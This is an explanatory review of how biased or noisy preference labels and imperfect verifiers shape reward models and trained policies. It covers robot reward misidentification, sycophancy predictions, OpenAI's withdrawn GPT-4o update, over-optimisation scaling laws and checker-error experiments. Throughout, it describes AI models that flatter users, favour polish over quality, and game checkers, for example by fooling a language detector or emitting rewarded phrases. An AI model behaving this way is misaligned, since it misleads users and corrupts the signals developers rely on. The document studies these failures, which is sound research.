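Afsharrad and colleagues call the first pattern "systematic shift noise" and present it as a model of annotators who consistently misjudge how strong a preference is. But their formula sets the direction of the shift separately for each rating, so the shifts don't consistently favour one direction.

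Even if every rating shifts by one point, no label will favour the response that originally lost. A rating of 1 becomes 0 or 2, which turns a slight preference into a tie or a stronger preference. A tie becomes a slight preference in a random direction. We should therefore expect accuracy to stay stable, and this stability doesn't show that the model can withstand one-sided errors.

Three of the seven rating levels point in the wrong direction, so replacing half the ratings at random reverses about 21% of the original preferences. This share is closest to the 20% flip rate in Li's tests, but random replacement also turns some of the other labels into ties or changes their strength.

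The small differences under shifts are probably variation between training runs. The reasoning score rose from 0.804 with clean ratings to 0.881 when every rating was shifted, and there is no obvious reason why corruption would improve it. On RM-Bench, another test of reward models, average accuracy under shifts stayed between 0.647 and 0.673, compared with 0.654 for clean ratings. Replacing every rating with a random one lowered it to 0.452.

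A one-level shift towards the more polished response would be a better test of bias. It wouldn't reverse any clear preference either, but it would turn ties into preferences for the more polished response and slight preferences for the plainer response into ties. The reward model could learn to favour polish even though no originally better response had lost a comparison.

### Accurate rewards that produce bad policies

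Neither Shen's group nor Afsharrad's trained policies on the corrupted rewards. This is a serious omission because a learned reward can rank test pairs accurately and still produce a poor policy. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained rewards for simulated robots and found failures even with error-free labels. In a task where a robot had to feed a person with a spoon, the learned reward ranked 97.6% of test pairs correctly, but the policy trained on it succeeded only 60% of the time, compared with 99% for a policy trained on the true reward.

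In the training examples, the spoon nearly always approached from in front of the face, so the model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth. When the policy optimised this reward, the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and even behind the person's head.

Tien and colleagues then simulated four imperfect judges. One followed the Bradley-Terry formula and therefore made most of its mistakes on close pairs. Another gave less weight to earlier parts of a trajectory, a third skipped pairs in which both trajectories were poor, and the last flipped 10% of labels at random. Policies became much worse, but the reward models' test accuracy stayed high. With the Bradley-Terry judge and the judge that skipped pairs, test accuracy was at least as high as with error-free labels.

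The Bradley-Terry judge mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs. To see why the reward learned from its labels failed, Tien and colleagues used EPIC, which measures the distance between two reward functions and is zero when they are equivalent. The distances below are from the true reward in the feeding task.

| Labels used to train the reward | On the reward model's training data | On data from policy training |
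|---|---|---|
| Error-free | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Bradley-Terry judge | 0.136 | 0.164 |

The reward model trained on imperfect labels was closer to the true reward on the data used to fit it, but farther from it on the policy's behaviour. A test set drawn from the original data would therefore have ranked the wrong reward model higher. The results are averages over only three runs, and the differences are modest.

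In the same feeding task, the imperfect labels were also associated with policies that moved farther from the training data, with estimated divergence rising from 4.7 to 13.2. But in a reaching task with the largest dataset, it fell slightly, from 7.4 to 6.7. Small, unbiased errors can therefore make a fragile reward worse, but the evidence doesn't establish one mechanism for every task.

### The missing test of one-sided errors

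These experiments cover several patterns, but none deliberately favours a surface feature in close comparisons.

| Researchers | Main error pattern | How they tested the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Random flips on any pair | Accuracy and confidence |
| Wu | Random swaps, or swaps of a whole margin band | Accuracy and margin; best-of-N selection for random swaps |
| Li and colleagues | Every label flipped in a band of small learned margins | Policies in simulated control tasks |
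| Afsharrad and colleagues | Balanced rating shifts, or random ratings | Accuracy |
| Tien and colleagues | Unbiased errors on close pairs, and other judging faults | Accuracy and policies in simulated control tasks |

A direct test could start with two copies of a set of 1,000 close comparisons labelled by experts. Each comparison pairs a plain response with a polished one, and the plain response is better in half of them. In the first copy, the researchers would flip 300 labels, all from pairs where the plain response is better. In the second, they would flip 150 labels from those pairs and 150 from pairs where the polished response is better. Both copies would have an error rate of 30%, but the labels would favour the polished response in 80% of comparisons in the first copy and 50% in the second.

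The researchers would then train a reward model and a policy on each copy, keeping the clear comparisons and everything else the same. Experts would judge the policies' responses without knowing which copy each policy was trained on. If the policy trained on the first copy produced more polished but worse answers, the direction of the errors would be the likely cause, because both copies would have the same number of errors at the same distances from the boundary.

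## Predicting how a policy exploits the biased reward

Until someone runs that experiment, we have to calculate how a policy would respond to a biased reward. The response depends on the learned reward, the optimisation strength and what the starting model already writes. The starting model matters because training under the usual penalty makes some of its responses more common and others rarer.

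The lenient judges moved the acceptance boundary from 0 to −0.51. Suppose the quality of the starting model's outputs is normally distributed with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. The biased reward model then scores 31% of outputs as good, and 49% of those lie between the two boundaries, where a response is more likely bad than good. For simplicity, we count every response below 0 as bad. With the boundary at 0, only 16% of outputs would score as good, and none of them would count as bad.

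### Why a yes/no reward stops helping at the shifted line

Suppose the policy earns a reward of 1 for any output above the learned boundary and 0 for any other. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of every accepted output by the same factor, *e*^β. A response of quality −0.4 therefore gains as much as one of quality 2, and the relative proportions of accepted outputs stay the same. At β = 3, 90% of outputs score as good, but 49% of those are still bad. The share of outputs between the two boundaries has grown from 15% to 44%.

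Training on this reward helps at first because it removes the worst outputs. The share of bad outputs falls from 84% to 54% at β = 3, but no optimisation strength can bring it below 49%. Average quality levels off at 0.13, compared with 0.53 if the boundary were in the right place. Once every output scores as good, there is no more reward to gain and the policy stops changing, so its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model can't exceed log(1/0.31), or about 1.16.

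A graded reward behaves differently if it keeps the right order. Suppose judges label 20% of bad responses as good at every level of quality, and the policy is trained on the log-odds of a "good" label. This reward is

$$s(x) = \log\big(0.25 + 1.25\,e^{x}\big).$$

The biased reward is zero at the shifted line, *x* = −0.51, and keeps rising beyond it. It rises at a rate of 0.40 per unit of quality at *x* = −2, 0.75 at the shifted line and 0.97 at *x* = 2. Without labelling errors, the rate would be 1 everywhere. The judges' leniency therefore weakens the policy's incentive to improve mainly for very poor responses. The policy still has most of the normal incentive to improve a response that has just crossed the line.

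| Optimisation strength β | Bad outputs, yes/no reward | Bad outputs, graded reward from lenient judges | Bad outputs, graded reward without errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 1 | 72% | 58% | 50% |
| 2 | 61% | 24% | 16% |
| 3 | 54% | 5% | 2% |

The yes/no reward has a much smaller range, so the same β doesn't apply the same pressure in each column. More importantly, the yes/no column never falls below 49%, while the other two approach zero.

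### When polish costs quality

The graded reward worked because its errors depended only on quality. In the pairwise example, judges favoured polish in close comparisons, which produced the reward *r* = quality + 0.905 × polish. The policy can therefore earn more reward by increasing either quality or polish.

Suppose quality and polish are jointly normal in the starting model's outputs, each with a variance of 1, and their correlation is −0.8. This could happen if answers have a length limit and each friendly line takes the place of a useful fact. The optimal policy weights every output by *e*^(β*r*). Weighting a normal distribution in this way shifts its means without changing its spread, and the mean of each property moves by β times the covariance between that property and the reward. For quality *q* and polish *p*,

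$$\mathrm{Cov}(q,\; q + 0.905\,p) = 1 + 0.905 \times (-0.8) = 0.276,$$

$$\mathrm{Cov}(p,\; q + 0.905\,p) = -0.8 + 0.905 = 0.105.$$

Each unit of optimisation strength therefore raises mean quality by 0.276. If the reward put no weight on polish, each unit would raise mean quality by 1 and lower polish by 0.8.

With a polish weight of *w*, mean quality changes by 1 − 0.8*w* per unit of β, so quality falls as β increases if *w* is above 1.25. At *w* = 1.5, each unit of β lowers mean quality by 0.2 but raises the average learned reward by 0.85, so the policy would appear to be improving to a developer who watched only the learned reward.

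Comparing the two rewards at the same β slightly exaggerates the loss of quality at *w* = 0.905, because the biased reward varies less between outputs and so moves the policy less. At the same divergence from the starting model, the policy trained on the biased reward gains 45% as much quality as one trained on the correct reward. Best-of-N selection gives the same ratio. The best of 16 responses by the biased reward scores 0.80 above average on the quality scale, compared with 1.77 when selecting by quality alone.

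These results depend on the correlation between quality and polish as much as on the labels. If the two were independent, each unit of β would raise quality by one unit, and the policy would also become more polished. If their correlation were 0.5, quality would rise by 1.45. A developer can find the polish weight by auditing the labels, but also has to sample the starting model to learn whether rewarding polish reduces the gain in quality.

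### How to predict the direction of change

The covariance calculation is a special case of a theorem by Shapira and colleagues. Let *g* be any measure of a behaviour in a response. For example, *g* could be 1 if the response endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects the belief. For the optimal policy π\* at optimisation strength β,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\big(g,\, e^{\beta r}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{\beta r}\big]}.$$

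We can estimate everything on the right-hand side from the starting model's responses and their rewards, before any training. If *g* is 0 or 1, the behaviour becomes more common exactly when the average of *e*^(β*r*) is higher among responses that show it than among those that don't.

The size of the change also depends on *P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the behaviour's starting frequency. A low starting frequency delays the change, but strong optimisation can still produce it. Suppose every agreeing response has a reward 0.905 higher than every correction. At β = 3, a model that starts at 1% agreement reaches 13%, while one that starts at 50% reaches 94%. At β = 5, the model that started at 1% agrees in 48% of its responses. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge, which rarely endorses false beliefs to begin with, is almost immune, but in this example that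 holds only when optimisation is weak.

When optimisation is weak, *e*^(β*r*) is close to 1 + β*r*, which simplifies the rule. Shapira and colleagues prove that if the covariance between agreement and the reward itself, averaged over prompts, is positive, then agreement increases for every sufficiently small β. For a single prompt, the covariance is positive when agreeing responses have a higher mean reward than corrections, which they call the mean-gap condition.

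Strong optimisation can reverse that prediction, because a few very high rewards dominate the average of *e*^(β*r*). We can illustrate this by putting numbers into a general construction from Shapira and colleagues. Suppose the starting model agrees half the time and every agreeing response has a reward of 1. The clearest 5% of corrections have a reward of 3, and the rest have a reward of 0. The mean reward is 1 for agreement and 0.15 for correction, so weak optimisation should favour agreement. At β = 1, the policy does agree more often, in 58% of responses. But it agrees in only 26% at β = 2 and 5% at β = 3, because it has learned to write the clearest corrections.

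The reversal is beneficial in this example. If the rewards of the two groups were swapped, agreement would fall to 42% at β = 1 and then rise to 95% at β = 3. Training would appear to make the policy more honest in a short trial run, but the full run would make it less honest.

Best-of-N selection has its own exact rule. Let *U* be a response's reward quantile, meaning the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher. If we ignore ties, the change in the behaviour is

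$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\big(g,\, U^{N-1}\big).$$

Selection multiplies the probability of each response by *N U*^(*N*−1). With *N* = 4, a response at the 90th percentile becomes 2.9 times as common and one at the 99th percentile 3.9 times. With *N* = 64, a response at the 99th percentile becomes 34 times as common, but one at the 90th becomes only one-twelfth as common. When *N* is large, only the top of the ranking matters, so a developer who plans to select from 64 candidates needs to know which kind of response has the highest scores, not just which kind scores better on average.

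### When judges favour agreement but the average reward doesn't

The mean gap is connected to the labels because it equals the average log-odds of winning a mixed pair when the Bradley-Terry formula holds, as in the polish example. Shapira and colleagues call this average the mixed-pair bias statistic. They prove that the statistic also has the same sign as the mean gap under other formulas that turn reward differences into probabilities, if the reward model uses the formula that generated the preferences.

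This average isn't the same as the share of comparisons that agreement wins. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so servile that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of mixed comparisons overall. But a 60% win rate has log-odds of 0.405 and a 1% win rate has log-odds of −4.595, so the average is

$$0.9 \times 0.405 + 0.1 \times (-4.595) = -0.095.$$

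Agreeing responses therefore have a lower mean reward than corrections, even though judges prefer them more than half the time. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen at any average win rate below 100% if the rare losses are large enough. The preferences in this example fit the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, whereas the sign reversal for the circular preferences described earlier came from a poor fit.

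Training can increase agreement despite the negative mean. If the starting model agrees half the time, agreement falls only while β is below about 0.1. It rises to 57% at β = 1 and 75% at β = 3, because training quickly eliminates the servile responses and the remaining agreeing responses usually score higher than corrections. At any realistic training strength, the developer should compare the averages of *e*^(β*r*), which predict this rise, rather than the average rewards.

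Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why judges might favour agreement. Agreement can feel more supportive, even to a judge who knows the user is wrong, or the judge may share the user's misconception. They conjecture that the second reason matters most when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses. If so, having someone else judge them should make the reward less sycophantic, but they have not tested this.

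### Agreement in public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement in practice, using questions from factual datasets such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. They had the user either hesitantly suggest an answer or challenge the model's first answer by asking if it was sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses when told to support the user's view and 64 when told to be accurate and correct mistakes. Public reward models trained on human comparisons then scored all 128 responses.

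Responses that agreed with the user had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. All three reward models, which ranged from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, had similar shares, so a larger model didn't solve the problem.

The researchers then split the prompts into those where the average reward favoured agreement and those where it favoured correction. They drew new responses from a different language model, without the special instructions, and used best-of-N selection. As *N* increased, the selected response agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less often on the others. Some match was likely because the split and the selection used the same reward model, but the result shows that a reward gap measured on one model's responses can predict how selection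 shifts another's.

The second language model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it. Both versions were existing public models, so we can't attribute the increase to the reward gaps in the experiment.

The 30–40% figure may partly reflect style, because the instructions to support the user could also have made the responses warmer or more assertive. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for length or strength of sentiment. Some prompts also have no false belief to correct, so rewarding agreement on them isn't an error. In one of their examples, a user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

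The experiment measures bias towards agreement, but not whether that bias is concentrated at small margins. Shapira and colleagues didn't estimate the quality gap between responses or examine the labels used to train the reward models. A right answer and a wrong one are far apart by a standard that values accuracy, but they may look close to a judge who doesn't know the answer. In that case, the bias would come from judges misjudging the margin, not from truly close comparisons. Separating these explanations would require expert ratings of the quality gap in each training pair.

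### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-known case of a policy that became too agreeable is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw on 28 April. OpenAI reported that the updated model flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

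According to the fuller account, the update included the new reward signal from users' ratings and changes to memory and the training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose the primary signal scores an agreeable answer 0.3 lower than a candid one, while user feedback scores it 0.5 higher. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the agreeable answer scores 0.14 lower overall. If the two signals have equal weight, it scores 0.10 higher, and training moves the policy toward agreeable answers even though the users' bias hasn't changed. When the two answers have nearly equal rewards, a small change in weights can reverse the policy's behaviour.

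OpenAI's checks before release mostly looked good. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but this was weak evidence of quality because the trial relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had been added to the reward. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway, which it later called the wrong decision.

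The case fits the idea that one-sided labels can change a policy. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. If so, and if users favour agreeable answers, the errors are mostly bad responses that users rated as good, and such errors lower an acceptance boundary. Users also rate answers to their own prompts, which is where Shapira and colleagues expect the most bias.

OpenAI published no error rates, margins or sample of the ratings, so we don't know whether users misjudged barely acceptable answers or approved of clearly bad ones. OpenAI also described its explanation as an early assessment, and it didn't report retraining the model without the user ratings to see if the problem disappeared. The incident is good evidence that optimising several reward signals together can produce a sycophantic model, but much weaker evidence about labels near the boundary.

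### Where the reward model has few labels

The calculations so far assume that the learned reward stays equally accurate as the policy changes, but training pushes outputs towards responses that were rare when the labels were collected. Suppose quality and polish are independent in the starting model, and the reward again gives polish a weight of 0.905. At β = 3, the policy's average output is 2.7 standard deviations more polished than the starting model's average, and more polished than 99.7% of the starting model's outputs. If the labelled pairs came from the starting model, almost none of them show how judges rate responses this polished.

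This can make true quality rise and then fall. Suppose unusual levels of polish reduce quality by 0.1 times the square of the polish score. The cost is at most 0.1 for responses within one standard deviation of average, too small to change many labels, but it is 2.5 for a response five standard deviations out. A reward model that fits a straight line to polish will miss it. Average quality then changes by

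$$\beta - 0.082\,\beta^2,$$

which peaks at a gain of about 3.1 when β is 6.1 and is back to zero at about 12.2. The learned reward rises throughout. Without the label bias, the polish weight would be zero and the policy would have no reason to move into that region. The bias gives the direction, and the lack of labels means that nothing in the reward stops the policy when it has gone too far.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this kind of rise and fall. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of human judges. They treated its scores as true quality and called them the gold reward. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on pairs of responses labelled by the large model, and optimised policies against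 the smaller models.

With *d* as the square root of the divergence from the starting model, the gold reward followed two simple curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the method and the reward model. The best-of-N curve has the same form as the polish example, with a peak at *d* = *a*/(2*b*). Gao and colleagues chose this form using data up to *N* = 1,000, then confirmed its predictions up to *N* = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller *b* in both formulas, so gold reward declined less. Penalizing the policy for moving away from the starting model did not measurably increase gold reward at a given divergence. The penalty's effect was much like stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

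They attribute the decline mainly to outputs outside the reward model's training distribution. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Simple random error in the reward would not explain the decline. If the true reward is normally distributed and the learned reward only adds independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a higher learned reward still raises the true reward, but by less than expected.

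None of this came from labelling errors, because the training labels always agreed with the gold model. Gao and colleagues say that mistakes by human labellers are an additional source of over-optimisation that their experiments don't capture. So a fall in true quality during training isn't enough to show that the labels were biased. More labels should reduce the over-optimisation they studied, as happened in their experiments, but shouldn't reduce a bias that the judges share.

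Methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, show the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also describes how often GPT-4 preferred these policies' responses to human-written ones. Smaller models, and models held closer to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length changed the trade-off but didn't prevent over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

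A reward model can have low error on the labelled data and still fail in this way. In a LessWrong post about a paper for the 2025 ICML conference, Lukas and five co-authors consider a bad policy whose outputs make up less than a fraction ε of the training data. A reward model can be completely wrong about those outputs while its average error stays below ε, and the bad policy may then be the one that maximises its reward. Their example is a chatbot that refuses dangerous requests except when it answers with a cat emoji in place of every space. Hardly any training data would cover that style, so a reward model could score such answers highly while adding almost nothing to its training error.

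Collecting data more cleverly doesn't always help. If there are 100 bad styles with no outputs in common, at least one of them must make up 1% or less of any dataset. This worst-case proof shows that a reward model with low error could have this fault, not that training is likely to produce it, and Lukas says that deep learning often does better than worst-case analysis suggests. However, one-sided labels repeatedly reward the same feature, which makes an error in that direction likely.

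Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculate how much improvement a given number of labels can support. In their model, the true rewards of responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. For *M* comparisons and a divergence of at most *K*, the average gain in true reward can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

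where *p* is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. The limit in *M* arises because comparisons say nothing about responses that no one compared, so a policy that chooses one of those can expect only an average reward. If *p* = 1, raising the number of comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 lifts this limit by only 24%. Allowing the policy to move much farther than the labels support brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation.

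They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters trained on its choices. As the number of comparisons rose from 600 to 300,000, the highest true reward that best-of-N selection reached grew roughly with the square root of log *M*. For the smallest model, log *M* fitted almost as well. The trend persisted, with a slightly looser fit, when they drew the labels at random from the Bradley-Terry formula, which changed 33.6% of them.

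Most of the errors in Aouad and colleagues' noisy labels were on close comparisons, but they favoured no surface feature, so more labels could average them out. In the earlier example where quality and polish had a correlation of −0.8, a correct reward would achieve the full gain of σ√(2*K*) that the divergence allows. A reward with a polish weight of 0.905 achieves only 45% of that gain, even with unlimited labels.

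## Watching training when near misses are rewarded

To test predictions like these, researchers need to know at every step of training which of a policy's outputs are good. Experts can't judge that many outputs, but a computer can check every answer if the task is a sum or a short program. Researchers can then misplace the acceptance boundary on purpose and track true performance alongside the reward.

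This kind of training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the reward model with a program called a checker or verifier, which gives each answer a reward, usually 1 or 0. People write most of these checkers by hand instead of fitting them to labels. The experiments therefore show how a policy exploits a misplaced boundary, but not whether labelling errors would cause one.

### Rewarding answers within 10%

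In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two language models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimals. One question was 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which equals 79.637. Training ran for 500 steps, and at each step the model answered 64 new questions four times.

They compared a correct checker with checkers that also accepted wrong answers within a set relative error, which is the size of the mistake divided by the size of the correct answer. Other checkers made random errors. In the example, a checker with a relative error limit of 0.1 accepts any answer between about 71.7 and 87.6. The table gives the share of right answers on 500 fresh questions after training.

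| Checker's errors during training | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 100% | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Accepts a random 20% of wrong answers | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |

When the checker accepted near misses, the share of wrong answers that earned a reward (the false-positive rate) rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. True performance improved at first and then stalled. The false-positive rate rose because the policy had stopped making large mistakes, and nearly all its remaining mistakes were small enough to pass the same checker.

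Training stalls because it depends on each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the average for the four answers to the same question, divided by their standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose the right answer is 79.637 and the other three are 80.2, 85 and 120. A correct checker gives only 79.637 a positive advantage. The lenient checker gives the same positive advantage to 79.637, 80.2 and 85, so the policy learns to avoid 120 but not to prefer the right answer to 85. Once all four answers are within the lenient checker's limit, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. The yes/no reward in the earlier calculation stopped helping for the same reason.

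The gain before the stall may also be smaller than it looks. Before training, Qwen answered 20.6% of questions correctly at the sampling setting used in training, but 53.3% at a setting that made its word choices less random. Part of the rise to 69.2% could therefore come from more consistent answers rather than better arithmetic.

The pattern held across three repeated runs and in a larger model, OLMo3-32B. However, the true performance of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been through instruction training, fell during training at every limit except the tightest, 0.0001. Egashira and colleagues think this model could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them put little pressure on it to improve.

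### Accepting near misses on one side

Egashira and colleagues then halved the accepted interval, so the checker accepted only near misses above the correct answer, or only those below it. This lowered the initial false-positive rate, but true performance ended up worse, especially for OLMo. A developer who chose the checker with the lower initial error rate would have picked the more harmful one.

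They suggest that the half-interval pushes the policy to overestimate or underestimate. Suppose the policy's answers to the example are normally distributed around the value it aims for, with a standard deviation of 5. If the checker accepts near misses on both sides, the policy does best by aiming for the correct answer, and 89% of its answers earn a reward. If the checker accepts only near misses above, aiming for the correct answer earns a reward 44% of the time, and aiming 4 too high raises this to 57%. Real arithmetic mistakes are less regular, but the incentive is similar. The full interval gives the policy no reason to prefer the right answer to a near miss, but only the half-interval gives a policy that still makes mistakes a reason to aim away from the right answer.

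### When the checker rejects right answers

Rejecting right answers did less damage, even when the errors were systematic. In one test, the checker rejected any right answer that contained a common marker for displayed equations. The models learned to leave the marker out, and their final scores were within half a point of those of models trained with a correct checker.

In a more extreme test, the checker rejected every right answer written in English, so nearly all right answers failed at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo fooled the language detector by adding repetitive English words. But if a checker rejects every answer to one type of question, the policy can't learn to work around the error, because it gets no useful signal from those questions.

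### How random errors scale the learning signal

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of checker errors and give a formula for the effect of random ones. If *r*\* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *f*_B and *f*_G are again the error rates on bad and good answers, the average reward is

$$f_B + (1 - f_B - f_G)\,r^*.$$

Subtracting the group average removes the constant *f*_B and leaves the true reward multiplied by *J* = 1 − *f*_B − *f*_G, the same factor that weakened the signal in labels on single responses. If a checker accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, *J* is 0.7.

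*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) predicts that the policy improves if *J* is positive, drifts if it is zero and gets worse if it is negative. With a positive *J*, errors slow training but don't change where it ends, so a *J* of 0.5 means roughly twice as many steps. In the paper's experiments on Python problems, the direction of learning changed at *J* = 0, as predicted.

Errors affect the speed of learning through σ, the standard deviation of the rewards, as well as through *J*. Rad and colleagues show that the gap between the average advantages of right and wrong answers is *J*/σ. With the 20% and 10% error rates above, the gap is 70% of its error-free size if half the answers are right, but only 47% if one in ten is right. Random errors therefore slow learning most on hard questions, where mistaken approvals make up more of the rewards.

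Gupta and Joshi describe further exceptions:

- With a fixed number of steps, a delay can become a loss. OLMo was still 13.5 points behind after 500 steps when the checker rejected half of its right answers.
- With a penalty for moving away from the starting model, training settles at a point that depends on *J*, so longer training may not close the gap.
- Models differ in their tolerance. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72% on a set of maths problems after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 76% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although its *J* was still 0.4.

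The effect also depends on how the errors are grouped. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and flipped 10% of the rewards. Flipping the rewards for all the answers to a question together gave a final score of 0.883, compared with 0.884 without errors. Flipping them one answer at a time gave 0.863, although both patterns have a *J* of 0.8. Flipping a question's whole group of answers reverses their advantages but keeps the contrast between right and wrong answers, while flipping single answers can scramble the order within the group. The 0.863 result comes from only two runs, and the validation set had only 90 problems.

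The formula assumes that errors depend only on whether an answer is right. A checker that accepts near misses breaks this assumption because its false-positive rate changes with the policy. As the false-positive rate approaches 100%, *J* approaches zero, which is consistent with the stall. A developer who measured *J* before training, however, would have expected only a delay.

### Conditional advantage

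Egashira and colleagues found that a checker can make a policy worse even if it never rejects a right answer. The formula never predicts this, because such a checker can't have a negative *J*. They rewarded every answer containing a chosen word, whether or not the answer was right. With "Certainly", true performance stalled at 64.3% for Qwen and 54.3% for OLMo. With "python", it fell to 0.6% and 2.0%, as the models wrote Python-like code in place of their usual working and then gave an arbitrary number as the answer.

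To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a pattern *t* as

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i),$$

where *S*_t is the set of answers that contain the pattern and *A*\* is the advantage each answer would have under a correct checker. It is positive if answers with the pattern tend to be better than other answers to the same question.

Suppose the four answers are 79.637, 80.2, 60 and 120. Only the first is right, so its true advantage is 1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. The pattern "within 10% of the correct answer" covers the first two answers and has a conditional advantage of 0.58. A word that appears only in the last two has a conditional advantage of −0.58. Being close to the correct answer usually correlates with being right, which helps to explain why rewarding near misses often produced a stall rather than a collapse.

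The researchers also trained OLMo on checkers that rewarded three-word phrases, one run per phrase. Four of the results show how the outcome depends on the conditional advantage and on how often the phrase appears before training.

| Rewarded phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
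| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

A phrase with a positive conditional advantage becomes more common along with right answers, so the reward stops distinguishing right from wrong. When the conditional advantage is negative, a rarer phrase usually disappears before the policy can exploit it, but a common phrase can take over. When the phrase was "reason step by", the model ended up repeating the instructions instead of answering.

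Even the "rare" phrases appeared in at least 5% of answers, because the researchers excluded any below that level. They also stopped 18 runs early because of a time limit. So the two measures are useful warning signs, but the experiment doesn't give a safe threshold for either.

When a reward model favours polish, the conditional advantage of polish has much the same role as the correlation between quality and polish had in the earlier calculation.

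The errors did less harm when they were less consistent. When an answer containing "python" earned the undeserved reward only half the time, training was close to normal. This may not hold for reward models trained on human labels. Human judges favour polish in only some comparisons, but a reward model fitted to their labels gives the same response the same score every time, so it can reward polish consistently.

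### Using a correct checker on some steps

Egashira and colleagues also tested whether occasional use of a correct checker would prevent the damage. When they used it on one step in ten, the stalls mostly turned into delays. That rate only slowed the collapse caused by "python", but using the checker on every second step prevented it.

In most cases, the policy kept producing the rewarded pattern, and the false-positive rate still rose to 100%. The policy learned to combine the pattern with correct arithmetic. The faulty checker then rewarded every answer, so all advantages were zero on the steps that used it, and the policy learned only from the steps that used the correct checker. Training on a reward can therefore restore true performance without removing a surface feature that raises the reward.

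### Leaky tests that did little harm

Accepting wrong answers doesn't always limit a policy's improvement. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied tests that developers use to train models on Python problems. Each problem has about three tests, and some wrong programs pass them all. Zhang did five training runs with these tests and five with a separate set of about 105 tests per problem. Every run started from Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct and lasted 400 steps on the same 250 problems.

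The models trained on the leaky tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward during training, but scored only 0.20 points lower than the other group on new problems. The upper confidence bound on this gap was 0.75 points, within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance. However, both groups improved by only about 2 points on new problems, so a loss of 0.75 would be about a third of the gain.

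The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger test set barely changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. About half of the failing programs were truly wrong. Most of the others failed because of faults in the larger test set or because they ran out of time.

Zhang could predict which problems would leak most by running 16 programs per problem from the untrained model through both sets of tests. Problems with more leaks in this check also tended to have more during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The untrained models already wrote programs with the same wrong outputs, so Zhang concludes that the tests rewarded existing mistakes rather than teaching new ones. The share of false positives also didn't grow in longer runs of 800 steps with two other small models, although the result for one of them was too weak to rule out a modest rise.

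The arithmetic experiments may have turned out differently because near misses in arithmetic have something in common. A policy can learn to give roughly the right answer to any sum, but finding a wrong program that passes three tests on one problem helps it little with the next. This explanation fits Zhang's finding that the 55 wrong programs on the most persistent leak were all different.

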